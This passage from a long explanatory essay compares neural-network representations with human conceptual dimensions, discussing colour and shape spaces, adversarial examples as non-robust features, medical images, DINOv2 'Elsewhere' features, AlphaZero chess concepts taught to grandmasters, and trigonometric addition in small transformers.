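| Grain size | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Organization | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Strength of colour | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Roughness | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Red–green hue | 0.32 | 0.75 |

The rotation can't have produced most of this agreement, because with eight adjustable directions and 360 rocks, random positions would typically yield a correlation of about 0.15. GPT-4o's low figure for hue rose to 0.80 when the researchers gave its space ten dimensions instead of eight, so its ratings did reflect hue, but only slightly.

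Still, the axes match only after the rotation. The ratings contain a direction for shininess, but the method doesn't show that the model has a separate axis for it. The model may lack one, just as the first tile network lacked a separate axis for lightness.

In an earlier experiment, people learned to sort 120 of the rocks into ten categories and made many mistakes. The spaces from GPT-4o and Llama 4 predicted their choices better than the space built from human similarity ratings did. One likely reason is that most pairs of rocks had only one or two human ratings, which made the human space noisy.

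### Shape

Shape is harder to test because researchers haven't agreed on its dimensions. *Grounding Psychological Shape Space in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Bechberger and Kühnberger, 2021) starts from an experiment in which 62 people rated the similarity of 60 line drawings. Multidimensional scaling of the ratings gave a four-dimensional space with separate directions for length relative to width, line curvature, and orientation.

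Bechberger and Kühnberger trained a network to classify sketches and then fitted a linear map from its activations to positions in a space of human dimensions. For drawings left out of the fitting, the map explained 52% of the variation in position. This rose to 58% when they trained the network on the human positions and the classes together. The best result, 61%, was for a simpler two-dimensional space, and they call it "clearly not good enough for practical applications". The gain from joint training isn't evidence that the network recovered the human dimensions, because the researchers had assigned units to those dimensions, much as the designers of the conceptual VAE did.

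One version of the network matched people's distances better than the standard version, with a rank correlation of 0.33 instead of 0.27, but the linear map explained only 45% of the variation in that version. A network's distances can therefore move closer to people's while its human dimensions become harder to read.

Networks trained to redraw the sketches did worst, reaching at most 26% before joint training, whereas the masked autoencoders did best on colour. The comparison is loose because the networks were very different, but it suggests that the same kind of training can work well for one human domain and not another.

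Some networks also appear to recognize objects without using overall shape. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) cut up six black silhouettes that the network VGG-19 had classified correctly, including a camel and a violin, and rearranged the parts. This destroyed the overall shape but kept most of the local curves. The correct label was still among the network's five highest-ranked labels for five of the six silhouettes. People who saw the scrambled silhouettes for one second identified 23% of them.

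Then the researchers kept the overall shapes but gave them jagged edges. People identified 92% of these, and the network identified none. Some of its guesses were curly-haired dogs, presumably because jagged edges look like fur. Six silhouettes is a small sample, but the difference between people and the network was very large.

Later vision models rely more on shape. A common test uses pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. In 2023, Google researchers reported that a model with 22 billion parameters classified 87% of these pictures by shape, compared with about 96% for people and 20% to 30% for many older networks. But the cat with elephant skin keeps both its overall outline and local details such as the curve of each ear. A model could classify it as a cat from those details alone, so the test doesn't show that newer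 models have overcome the problem Baker and colleagues found.

Another drawback of familiar objects is that people may judge two drawings as similar because both show birds. Mukherjee and Rogers therefore compared five networks with people on drawings of both recognizable and novel objects in *Using drawings and deep neural networks to characterize the building blocks* (2025). A good way to repeat the 2018 experiment on current models would be to use scrambled and jagged versions of novel shapes.

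### Objects and the odd one out

For everyday objects, researchers can derive the dimensions from people's choices in the odd-one-out task, which Dorszewski and colleagues also used. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains that the third object gives a context for comparing the other two. Tomato and milk go together when the third object is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not when it is wine. The largest collection has 4.7 million choices about 1,854 objects, from 12,340 participants.

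To explain the choices, a program gives each object an amount on each of a number of dimensions. It keeps most amounts at zero and allows none to be negative. The similarity of two objects is the sum of the products of their amounts. Suppose the dimensions are yellow, food and round, with these amounts:

- lemon: (2, 3, 1)
- banana: (2, 3, 0)
- tennis ball: (2, 0, 3)

Lemon and banana score 4 + 9 = 13, lemon and ball 4 + 3 = 7, and banana and ball 4, so the tennis ball is the odd one out. If the two fruits had only 1 on the food dimension, lemon and banana would score 5, so the lemon would go with the ball and the banana would be the odd one out.

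Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, also found a difference between people and VGG-16, a network closely related to the one in the silhouette experiment. They simulated 20 million choices from the network's activations, which gave 70 dimensions, compared with 68 from people's choices. Most of the human dimensions concerned what things are or what they are for, whereas the network's were mainly visual or a mixture of the two. The network's dimensions included green, round, boxy and tube-shaped, so it did represent some simple shapes.

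The two sets of similarities had a correlation of 0.55, and the best-matching pair of dimensions reached 0.80. Even dimensions that matched well differed in some ways. For example, one of the network's dimensions looked like "animal", but it was also high for cages and mesh and low for some animals.

The researchers had already checked their names for the network's dimensions by highlighting the relevant parts of pictures, generating new pictures, and changing colours and shapes. All three checks largely supported the names. Only the comparison with people revealed the cages in the "animal" dimension. A linear map from the network's activations also explained at least 75% of the variation in every dimension. So the network's "animal" dimension can be read from its activations and has a plausible name, but it isn't quite the same as the human one.

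Changde Du and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, applied a similar method to ChatGPT-3.5, which handled only text, and Gemini Pro Vision, which also accepted pictures. They analysed 4.7 million choices and derived 66 dimensions each for people and the two models, according to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026). People could easily interpret the models' dimensions, such as "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern". These dimensions also matched activity in brain regions that respond to faces and places. Xinhua (2025) reported that models that accept pictures matched people's choices more closely.

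Language models, which are trained on text, seem to capture too little about how things look, whereas VGG-16, which was trained to classify photographs, gives appearance too much weight. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), representations from language models matched people's choices on the odd-one-out task less closely than people matched one another's, and they differed from people most clearly on visual dimensions.

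It's doubtful, though, that these are quality dimensions. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists 66 dimensions derived from human choices. Red, orange, white and black are each separate dimensions, as are "tubular" and "long or thin". Hue isn't on the list and couldn't be, because the method doesn't allow negative values, so one axis can't have opposite ends such as green and red. Many of the other dimensions, such as "food-related", are closer to categories than to qualities like pitch. A network could match all 66 and still lack the dimensions that the theory of conceptual spaces is about.

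### Why networks and people might agree

One explanation for the agreement is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They argued that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text. If human perception also models this reality, the representations of capable networks should come to resemble human ones too. In support of this, He, Trott and Khosla (2025) found in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* that separately trained vision and language networks share a semantic code that also agrees with human judgments.

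Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, replied that much of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. Wider layers give higher similarity scores even for unrelated representations, and reporting only the best-matching pair of layers also raises the score. Two networks with 30 layers each have 900 pairs to compare, and even if all 900 scores were independent noise, the highest would be about three standard deviations above the average. Larger models usually have more layers, so their highest scores can rise even when their representations are no more alike.

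After correcting for both effects, Gröger and colleagues found little evidence that models agree on the overall arrangement of items. They still found that models agree on which items are close neighbours, and they named this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) similarly argues that the relations between items converge but the distances don't.

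Two networks can agree on which items are neighbours and still differ greatly in their overall arrangement. Both might put fruit in one cluster, cars in another and tools in a third, but one might place the fruit next to the tools and the other next to the cars. Each item could have the same nearest neighbours in both networks, so they would agree perfectly by the local measure. But a quality dimension such as lightness has to order lemons, cars and hammers on one scale. If networks and people agree only on neighbours, they may not share any dimension that runs through the whole space.

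The reply may have gone too far, however. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that correcting a maximum over layers can itself make a global trend disappear, so global convergence remains an open question. It also points out that Huh and colleagues' evidence came from overlap between neighbours, although their claim was much broader.

Even complete convergence between networks wouldn't show that their concepts match people's. Pierucci and colleagues note that two networks could arrive at the same distinction and people could still have no concept for it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that networks might converge because they pick up the same spurious correlations, in which case convergence wouldn't show that they represent reality correctly.

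### The world or human-made data

Agreement with people may also come from the data, and for text models this is clearly a large part of the explanation. *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (2018) found that colour names partly follow the structure of human colour perception, so learning how people use the names reveals something about how colours look to them. This explanation is also consistent with the findings that simple word counts carried some of the colour structure that BERT did, and that newer models matched CIELAB best for basic colour words.

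Text conveys only what people put into words. In *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception*, people's descriptions of materials matched their visual judgments for broad categories but not for individual pictures. A text model that learned everything in such descriptions would still miss the visual details that distinguish individual pictures.

For vision models, the strongest evidence that human dimensions come from the world itself is in *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (2026). Its model describes each colour in natural scenes with a few active components, as a sparse autoencoder does. Without captions or colour names, it learned components that correspond to the unique hues, the red, yellow, green and blue that people see as pure. The paper also reports that earlier models of this kind, applied to image patches, left colour,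 shape and lighting entangled, so natural scenes may provide human hues without separating colour from domains such as shape.

Training choices also make a large difference, which is hard to explain if the world alone determines the result. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) tested 162 models that learn from pictures and captions, and found that careful data selection mattered more than data quantity for human-like colour naming. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) suggests that detailed agreement about objects comes from language, because image models trained without it matched people only coarsely. Vision models also generally miss the way people nest categories, such as dogs within animals, according to *When AI “thinks” like us*, an announcement from a Max Planck Institute. Its researchers and their partners brought the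 models closer to people by training human similarity structure into them.

Even photographs without captions reflect human influence. Cameras record red, green and blue because human eyes have three types of colour receptor, so a digital photograph omits most of what people can't see. Photographers also choose what to photograph.

A better test would use a camera that also records ultraviolet light, which bees can see and people can't. Researchers could mount it on a robot and train a network on the pictures without captions. If the network still arranged red, orange, yellow and green in the human order, that would be good evidence that the order comes from the world. It might instead develop a main colour axis that depends on ultraviolet and put two white flowers that look the same to people at opposite ends.

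## Whether networks use non-human features that hold up on new data

A network could tell white flowers apart by their ultraviolet markings, which are real even though people can't see them. Networks trained on ordinary photographs may also use patterns that people can't see. Some of these patterns could be accidents that nobody would need to understand, because better training would remove them, but others might be real features of the things photographed.

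### Three conditions for a valid feature

A non-human feature is valid if it meets three conditions:

1. It predicts correctly on data that played no part in training.
2. The network relies on it, so changing the feature changes the output.
3. It isn't an accident of one dataset, so it still predicts correctly when the data come from somewhere else.

The third condition is easy to overlook because researchers often test a network on images from the same source as its training images. Suppose a packing house photographs its bananas under a lamp that leaves stripes in the pictures, too faint for people to notice. A network could learn to recognize bananas by the stripes. It would do well on new photographs from that packing house, and its answers would change if someone removed the stripes. But it would fail when the packing house replaced the lamp.

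A feature like this is a shortcut, but shortcuts can also be familiar things. Freiesleben mentions a network that tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

The best-known evidence for valid features that people can't see comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. In a famous case, reproduced in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020), a network classified a photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after a change that people couldn't detect.

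In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that such mistakes come from patterns that really do predict the right answer, not from flaws in the network, as many researchers had thought. The paper defines a feature as any function *f* that assigns a number to an image. If *y* is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, a feature is useful when the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) over all images *x* is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero even after the most damaging small change to each image.

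For example, suppose a fine pattern in the pixels gives +1 for 95% of cats and −1 for 95% of dogs, and the opposite value for the rest. Its usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. If ear shape is right only 80% of the time, its usefulness is 0.6. An invisible change to each image could make the fine pattern wrong every time, lowering its average to −1, but couldn't change the shape of the ears. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it favours the fine pattern.

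To find out whether real images contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nearly every label looks wrong:

1. They trained a network normally on a collection of photographs.
2. For each training photograph, they picked a new class and altered the pixels slightly until the network gave that class as its answer.
3. They labelled the altered photograph with the new class. To a person, it might still look like a dog but have the label "cat".
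4. They trained a new network on these photographs and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels.

They did this with CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and with a reduced version of ImageNet. In one version, they chose the new class at random. In another, the old class determined the new one, so every image of a dog might be assigned the class "frog".

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images |
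|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, new class at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new class determined by the old | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing. In the random version, the alterations might have made some visible features fit the new labels slightly better, and Gabriel Goh found that this accounts for a small part of the accuracy. But in the other version, a network that learned what dogs look like would call every ordinary dog a frog and score close to zero. The actual network could reach 43.7% only by learning patterns that people can't see and that also occur in ordinary photographs.

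Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the patterns are real features of the data. They argue that, to a classifier, a tail or an ear is no more natural than any other equally predictive signal. Their conclusion would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since both would have learned the same patterns. In a test of five network designs, those that learned more from the altered photographs were also easier to fool with adversarial examples made for the original network.

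They also conclude that as long as networks rely on these patterns, explanations can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. This goes beyond the experiment, which shows that the patterns are fragile and hard to see, not that people couldn't understand them. A fine weave in cloth might be just as fragile and still be easy to describe under a magnifying glass.

People may also share some of the network's responses. In a 2019 study that Buckner describes, Zhou and Firestone showed people images that looked meaningless but that networks classified with confidence. When people had to choose the label a computer would give, they did much better than chance on most of the images. Those images had visible patterns, so the result may not apply to changes nobody can see.

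### Bugs and interference

The explanation doesn't cover every adversarial example. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed how to make adversarial examples that exploit a quirk of a single network. They don't fool other networks, and a new network trained on them doesn't learn to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, since they claim only that useful invisible patterns exist, not that these patterns explain every mistake.

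Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) reproduced the original result in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and found a way to tell the two kinds of image alteration apart. They trained four more networks of the same design from different random starting points. An alteration that also changes the answers of those four probably uses a pattern in the data, while one that changes only the answer of the network it was made for is a bug.

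They then flipped, cropped and slightly rotated the altered images and shifted their colours. Ordinary adversarial images kept their wrong label 95% of the time. Images made to fool only one network kept their wrong label 4% of the time, and 86% of them went back to the correct label. Very small alterations often exploited bugs, while larger ones mostly used patterns in the data. The bugs fail the third condition because they don't even carry over to another network with the same training.

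Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer a different explanation of adversarial examples, which may not need any non-human features. A layer can represent more features than it has numbers if their directions overlap a little, which is called superposition. This normally does little harm because few features are active at once. But suppose 50 features unrelated to cats each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, and an attacker raises each of them by 0.2. Each one adds only 0.02 to the reading for "cat", but together they add 1, which could be enough to change the answer. The alteration would look like noise because it combines 50 features unrelated to cats.

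In small networks that had to fit 100 features into 20 units, Gorton and Lewis found that more overlap between features generally made a network easier to fool. Training on adversarial examples reduced the overlap. They couldn't control overlap directly in ResNet18, a real image network, but sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of its robust versions more accurately, which suggests that those versions had less overlap.

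If this explanation is right, the invisible patterns could be mixtures of features that are each familiar, and a network could learn from wrongly labelled photographs because the alterations contain combinations of useful features. But networks of other designs also learned from photographs altered to fool one network, so features would have to overlap in similar ways across designs. They may do so because networks with similar training data face similar pressure to save space, but the experiments on overlap don't test this.

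### Artefacts that predict

Buckner thinks the argument over bugs and features leaves out a third possibility. A pattern could be an artefact, which is introduced by processing but still carries information. For example, a lens flare in a photograph is not part of the scene, but people can use it to infer something about where the light is coming from.

Another example comes from signal processing, where engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps, the sum overshoots, and adding more waves narrows the overshoot but doesn't remove it. Engineers can use the overshoot to locate the jump, even though it gives a poor estimate of the signal's height there.

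Buckner gives the example of visual migraines he had while living in Germany, which came only when he cycled through one forest where sunlight flickered through the trees. The jagged shapes he saw perfectly predicted that he was in that forest on a sunny day, but they were not part of the forest.

A pattern that people can't see isn't necessarily an artefact. Some birds have four types of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to people. Buckner also connects the problem to "grue". Even if evolution gave people a sense of similarity that works well for prediction, as Quine thought, another might work as well or better, and networks might have found one. According to Freiesleben, Boge uses his idea of functional concept proxies to draw a similar lesson from the 2019 experiment.

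Buckner suggests separating artefacts from features of the world by working out which design choices produce which patterns, checking whether different methods find the same pattern, and testing whether the pattern can be used to control outcomes. A pattern is unlikely to be an artefact if changing it in the real world changes the outcome. He applies this to protein folding, where networks may rely on complex patterns spread along the whole protein. If scientists could use those patterns to work out how to produce a particular fold, that would be strong evidence that the patterns are real.

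Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran a test much like the second of these in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They made one set of images that kept mainly the fragile patterns and another that kept mainly the robust features. They trained networks on each set in several ways, with and without labels, and measured how well a linear classifier could use what the networks had learned. On a small version of ImageNet, training with labels on the fragile patterns gave 65% of the accuracy obtained with ordinary images. For a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, the figure was only 14%. With robust features, the figures were 88% for training with labels and 86% for the diffusion model.

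Li and colleagues conclude that the fragile patterns are shortcuts that suit one way of learning. Their results do make the patterns look less like general properties of cats and dogs. But they extracted the patterns from a network trained with labels, and a method that learns without labels may not pick up the same patterns even if they are real.

The difference between artefacts and real features matters less to someone who wants to understand a network than to a scientist who wants to learn about proteins or forests. If a network relies on an artefact, people need to know about it to predict the network's answers. The scientist also needs to know whether the pattern exists outside the network.

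### Ordinary photographs and medical images

*MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) still cites the 2019 result as "robust evidence" that networks use features fundamentally different from human ones. Other researchers in 2026 have studied how the fragile patterns affect unaltered images.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared a standard network with one whose training on adversarial examples had made it less sensitive to fragile patterns. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, their answers were as follows:

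| | Robust network right | Robust network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network right | 33,071 | 5,002 |
| Standard network wrong | 2,140 | 9,787 |

If the fragile patterns explain all the disagreements, they help on 5,002 photographs and mislead on 2,140, a net gain of 2,862, or 5.7% of the total. But any two networks with different training disagree on some photographs, so the patterns probably explain only some of the disagreements.

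When Zhang and colleagues removed the finest detail from the 2,140 photographs, the standard network got 31.8% of them right. This suggests that fine detail had misled it, though they had picked photographs it got wrong, so its accuracy could only go up. They also transplanted the fine detail from these photographs onto ones that both networks had classified correctly. The altered photographs took on the wrong label of the photograph that supplied the detail only 0.17% of the time.

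So the fine detail rarely has the same effect in another picture. If it meant something like "gibbon fur", it should make the network more likely to label other pictures "gibbon" too. The test is hard to pass, since the detail has to outweigh a whole picture of something else. But the result suggests that some of these patterns work only in combination with the rest of a particular photograph, which would make them very hard to name or learn.

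Medical images provide a better test of the third condition. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with random wrong labels on five collections of small medical images, including X-rays and tissue slides. To a specialist, the training images would have looked unchanged but mislabelled. Networks trained on them still scored 59% on ordinary tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on detecting pneumonia in ordinary chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%.

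The researchers also trained some networks normally and others with a method that discourages fragile patterns. They tested them all on ordinary images and on versions with blur, noise, changed contrast and similar faults. The table shows the results for two of the image collections, with accuracy averaged so that every class counts equally.

| Images | Normal training | Training that discourages fragile patterns |
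|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, ordinary | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| Tissue slides, with faults | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans, ordinary | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| Retinal scans, with faults | 27.7% | 60.9% |

Fragile patterns therefore raised scores by 10 to 12 points on ordinary images in these collections, but relying on them lowered scores by 21 to 33 points when the images had faults. On faulty retinal scans, which have four classes, the normally trained network did hardly better than guessing. Networks that had learned only the fragile patterns also mostly fell to just above chance, except on the pneumonia X-rays, where they still did well.

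This counts against the patterns, but it doesn't show that they are accidents of one dataset. Blur destroys fine detail whether or not the detail is meaningful. Glass that blocks ultraviolet light would also hide a flower's ultraviolet markings, though the markings would still be real. A fairer test would use clear images from another hospital with a different scanner. Mouton and colleagues say independent data of this kind would be useful. They also note that training on images with faults might have narrowed the gap.

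A hospital that never changed its scanner could benefit from such patterns for years. Its doctors could not tell from accuracy alone whether the network was detecting signs of disease or something like the stripes from the packing-house lamp.

### Features that are active everywhere except on the object

Some unexpected features are much easier to describe. In their study of DINOv2, Fel and colleagues looked at which features of their sparse autoencoder mattered most when a linear classifier named the object in a picture. For classes such as rabbit, fox and cat, the top three regularly included a feature that was active all over the picture except on the animal. They call these "Elsewhere" features.

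These features appear on grass or other background, but they disappear when the researchers remove the animal. Fel and colleagues describe what they represent as "not the object, but the object exists". A patch of grass can carry information about a rabbit because attention passes information between patches.

This can add to the classifier's evidence for a rabbit. Suppose the classifier averages each entry over 16 patches, multiplies each average by a weight of 2, and adds the results. A rabbit fills 4 patches, each with a "rabbit" entry of 4, and the other 12 patches each have an "Elsewhere" entry of 1. The averages are 1 and 0.75, so the score is 2 + 1.5 = 3.5.

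If a bush hides half the rabbit, the average for "rabbit" drops to 0.5. If enough of the rabbit is still visible to keep "Elsewhere" active on the other 14 patches, the average for "Elsewhere" rises to 0.875. The score is then 1 + 1.75 = 2.75, a drop of about a fifth. Without "Elsewhere", the score would have dropped by half, from 2 to 1. Fel and colleagues suggest that spreading the evidence in this way could help the model handle partly hidden objects.

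It also makes heatmaps misleading. A map of where the feature is active would highlight the grass, and a person might conclude that the classifier recognizes rabbits by their surroundings, as with the huskies and the snow. To find out what the feature depends on, researchers have to cover parts of the picture and see when the activation disappears.

People also think in terms of "not here", as when someone looking for their keys knows that they are in the house but not in this drawer. The description also lets people predict that the feature will be active on a new picture of a lawn with a rabbit and inactive on the same lawn without one. But the classifier uses the feature in an unfamiliar way, because people don't recognize a rabbit by noticing that the grass around it isn't a rabbit.

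Negating a convex concept usually produces one that isn't convex, but people understand "not medium" as easily as "working day". A network's use of negation is therefore not beyond human understanding.

### Which cases meet all three conditions

The fragile patterns in photographs meet the first condition, because networks that learned only from them did far better than chance on ordinary images. They also meet the second, at least as a group, because altering them changes a network's answers and networks trained to ignore them lose accuracy. There is less evidence that they meet the third. They carry over to networks with other starting points and designs, but this shows only that they aren't quirks of one network. Networks trained on the same photographs might all learn the packing-house stripes.

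The patterns in the pneumonia X-rays come closest to being non-human features that hold up on new data, because they avoid most of the faults that ruled out the other examples. But they might be specific to the hospital or scanner that produced the images. The experiment also doesn't show what the patterns are, so a radiologist might recognize them if software made them visible.

"Elsewhere" features probably meet the first two conditions. They recur across many classes, and in a linear classifier the importance score measures how much an entry contributes to the answer. The score doesn't measure how many pictures the classifier would get wrong without that entry. The features plausibly meet the third condition too, but many ImageNet photographs show one main object, and the features may behave differently in pictures of a crowded street. People can describe them in a few words, so they aren't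 non-human features.

None of these cases clearly shows a non-human feature that holds up on new data. AlphaZero's chess concepts may be better candidates, because the rules of chess are fixed, whereas data can vary with the camera or hospital it comes from.

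## What happened when people tried to understand non-human features

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and it plays much better than any person, so some of what it learned may be both correct and unfamiliar to people. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from the program and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. Unlike the researchers who trained new words for language models, they tested what the players had learned.

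### Finding chess concepts that people might lack

AlphaZero has a network that suggests moves and judges positions, and a search procedure that uses the network to play out many lines before choosing a move. In the 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues assume that AlphaZero prefers one line to another because of some concept, and that the concept is a direction in activation space. To find it, they look for a vector *v* such that

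*v* · *z*<sup>+</sup> ≥ *v* · *z*<sup>−</sup>

after each move. Here *z*<sup>+</sup> is the activation vector for a position in the line AlphaZero chose, *z*<sup>−</sup> is the one for a position in a line it rejected, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. If a plan works by avoiding something, the inequality runs the other way. Many vectors can satisfy these conditions, so the researchers take the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which makes most of the entries zero. As printed, the conditions would also allow a vector of nothing but zeros, so in practice the method presumably requires the two sides to differ by some margin.

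Suppose a layer has only two numbers. Subtracting the rejected line's numbers from the chosen line's gives (2, 1) after the first move and (2, −1) after the second. If the margin is 1, the smallest suitable vector is (0.5, 0). The second number gets no weight because it is higher for the chosen line after the first move but lower after the second.

Most of the vectors this produces are familiar or apply to only one position. To avoid familiar ones, the researchers started from positions where AlphaZero disagreed with an earlier version of itself that was 75 rating points weaker. They then checked whether a much weaker version could learn each concept, by training it on typical positions for the concept, along with AlphaZero's choices, and testing it on new ones. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

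To test for novelty, the researchers took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, and found the main directions of AlphaZero's activations in each set. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than those from human games, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

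The novelty test is indirect because it compares games rather than players' knowledge. Grandmasters might understand an idea but rarely reach positions where it applies.

### Teaching four grandmasters

According to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess, the players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The study keeps their scores anonymous. Each player chose a move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. A move counted as correct only if AlphaZero had also chosen it.

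The study gives percentages, and the counts in the table are the ones these imply for 12 or 16 puzzles per round:

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

Together, the players went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 52. If every puzzle were an independent trial, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 25, so luck is probably not the whole explanation. But the fourth player improved by only one puzzle.

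The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The second set of puzzles might have been easier, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty varied. The players might also have learned what kind of move AlphaZero tends to play, without learning any particular concept. A second group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions and then taken the same final test. The researchers did make this comparison for the student networks, and those trained on a concept's positions improved much more on that concept than those trained on random positions. Without the same comparison for people, we can't tell how much of the players' improvement came from learning the concepts. In the abstract of the published version, the researchers call the human study preliminary.

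The blog post also suggests that a player may know a concept and see that it applies, but reject the right move after miscalculating what follows. If so, the low first-round scores didn't show that the players lacked the concepts. The grandmasters' written comments are consistent with this, since in the final round they often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose a different one. Schut and colleagues attribute this to overthinking and the pull of familiar strategies.

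The concepts were partly familiar. One player solved none of the four puzzles for one concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. In one of the early puzzles, the player moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to a more advanced square, where Black would want to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the natural one. The detour weakened the area around Black's king, which later allowed White to sacrifice the queen. Strong players already know how to provoke a pawn move, but the sacrifice was more unusual.

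Learning sometimes failed too. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about playing for space while behind in material, but missed AlphaZero's move in another puzzle on the same concept after being taught it.

Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which ideas it treats as relevant to a position. It gives less weight to material and more to space and active pieces. In Gärdenfors's theory, this would be a difference in the weights of a concept's domains, not in its dimensions. That would make the concepts easier to learn, but weaker examples of something people lack.

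### Adding with angles

It is hard to judge whether a grandmaster has learned one of these concepts, partly because nobody can write down exactly what the concept is. Researchers have, however, written down almost everything about a small network that does arithmetic.

On a clock, 7 + 8 = 3. Most people would add the numbers to get 15 and subtract 12, or count on from 7. Another way is to turn the numbers into angles. Each hour is 30°, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. Their sum is 450°, one full turn plus 90°, and 90° is 3 o'clock.

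Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that a small transformer adds this way on a clock with 113 hours. They trained it on 30% of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, and it learned to add nearly all the other pairs correctly.

The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and combines them using two identities from trigonometry:

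cos(*α* + *β*) = cos *α* cos *β* − sin *α* sin *β*

sin(*α* + *β*) = sin *α* cos *β* + cos *α* sin *β*

For 210° and 240°, the cosines are −0.87 and −0.5, and the sines are −0.5 and −0.87. The first identity gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, which are the cosine and sine of 90°.

The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. On a single clock, the right answer, 3, scores 1, and its neighbors, 2 and 4, score 0.87. A second clock, on which each hour is 150°, separates them more clearly. The sum still lands on 3, but 2 and 4 are now 150° away and score −0.87. Over both clocks, the right answer gets a total of 2, its neighbors get 0, and no other answer gets more than 1. The real network uses five clocks, on which each step is 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113 of a full turn.

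Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by changing the network. It did significantly worse when they deleted any one of the five frequencies from its output, but its already tiny error fell by 70% when they deleted everything except those five. Removing the ten directions that carry the five cosines and five sines made the network worse than random guessing. Replacing 433 of the 512 units in one layer with formulas didn't change its accuracy.

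Nobody adds this way, but anyone who remembers some trigonometry can follow the method. There is no everyday word for a number's position on a clock where each step is 14/113 of a full turn, yet a person can work out that 5 is at 223°. The features are unfamiliar mainly because people use the same mathematics for other purposes.

This explanation may not apply to other networks trained on the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that different training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms. But the angles also appear elsewhere. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and the same identities in an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

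### Numbers in language models

Ordinary language models are a harder case than a network that does only one kind of sum. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for angles in three of them, GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, as they added numbers from 0 to 99. They found that each number has a position on a line and on each of several circles, much like the circles for weekdays. The line and circles together form a kind of helix.

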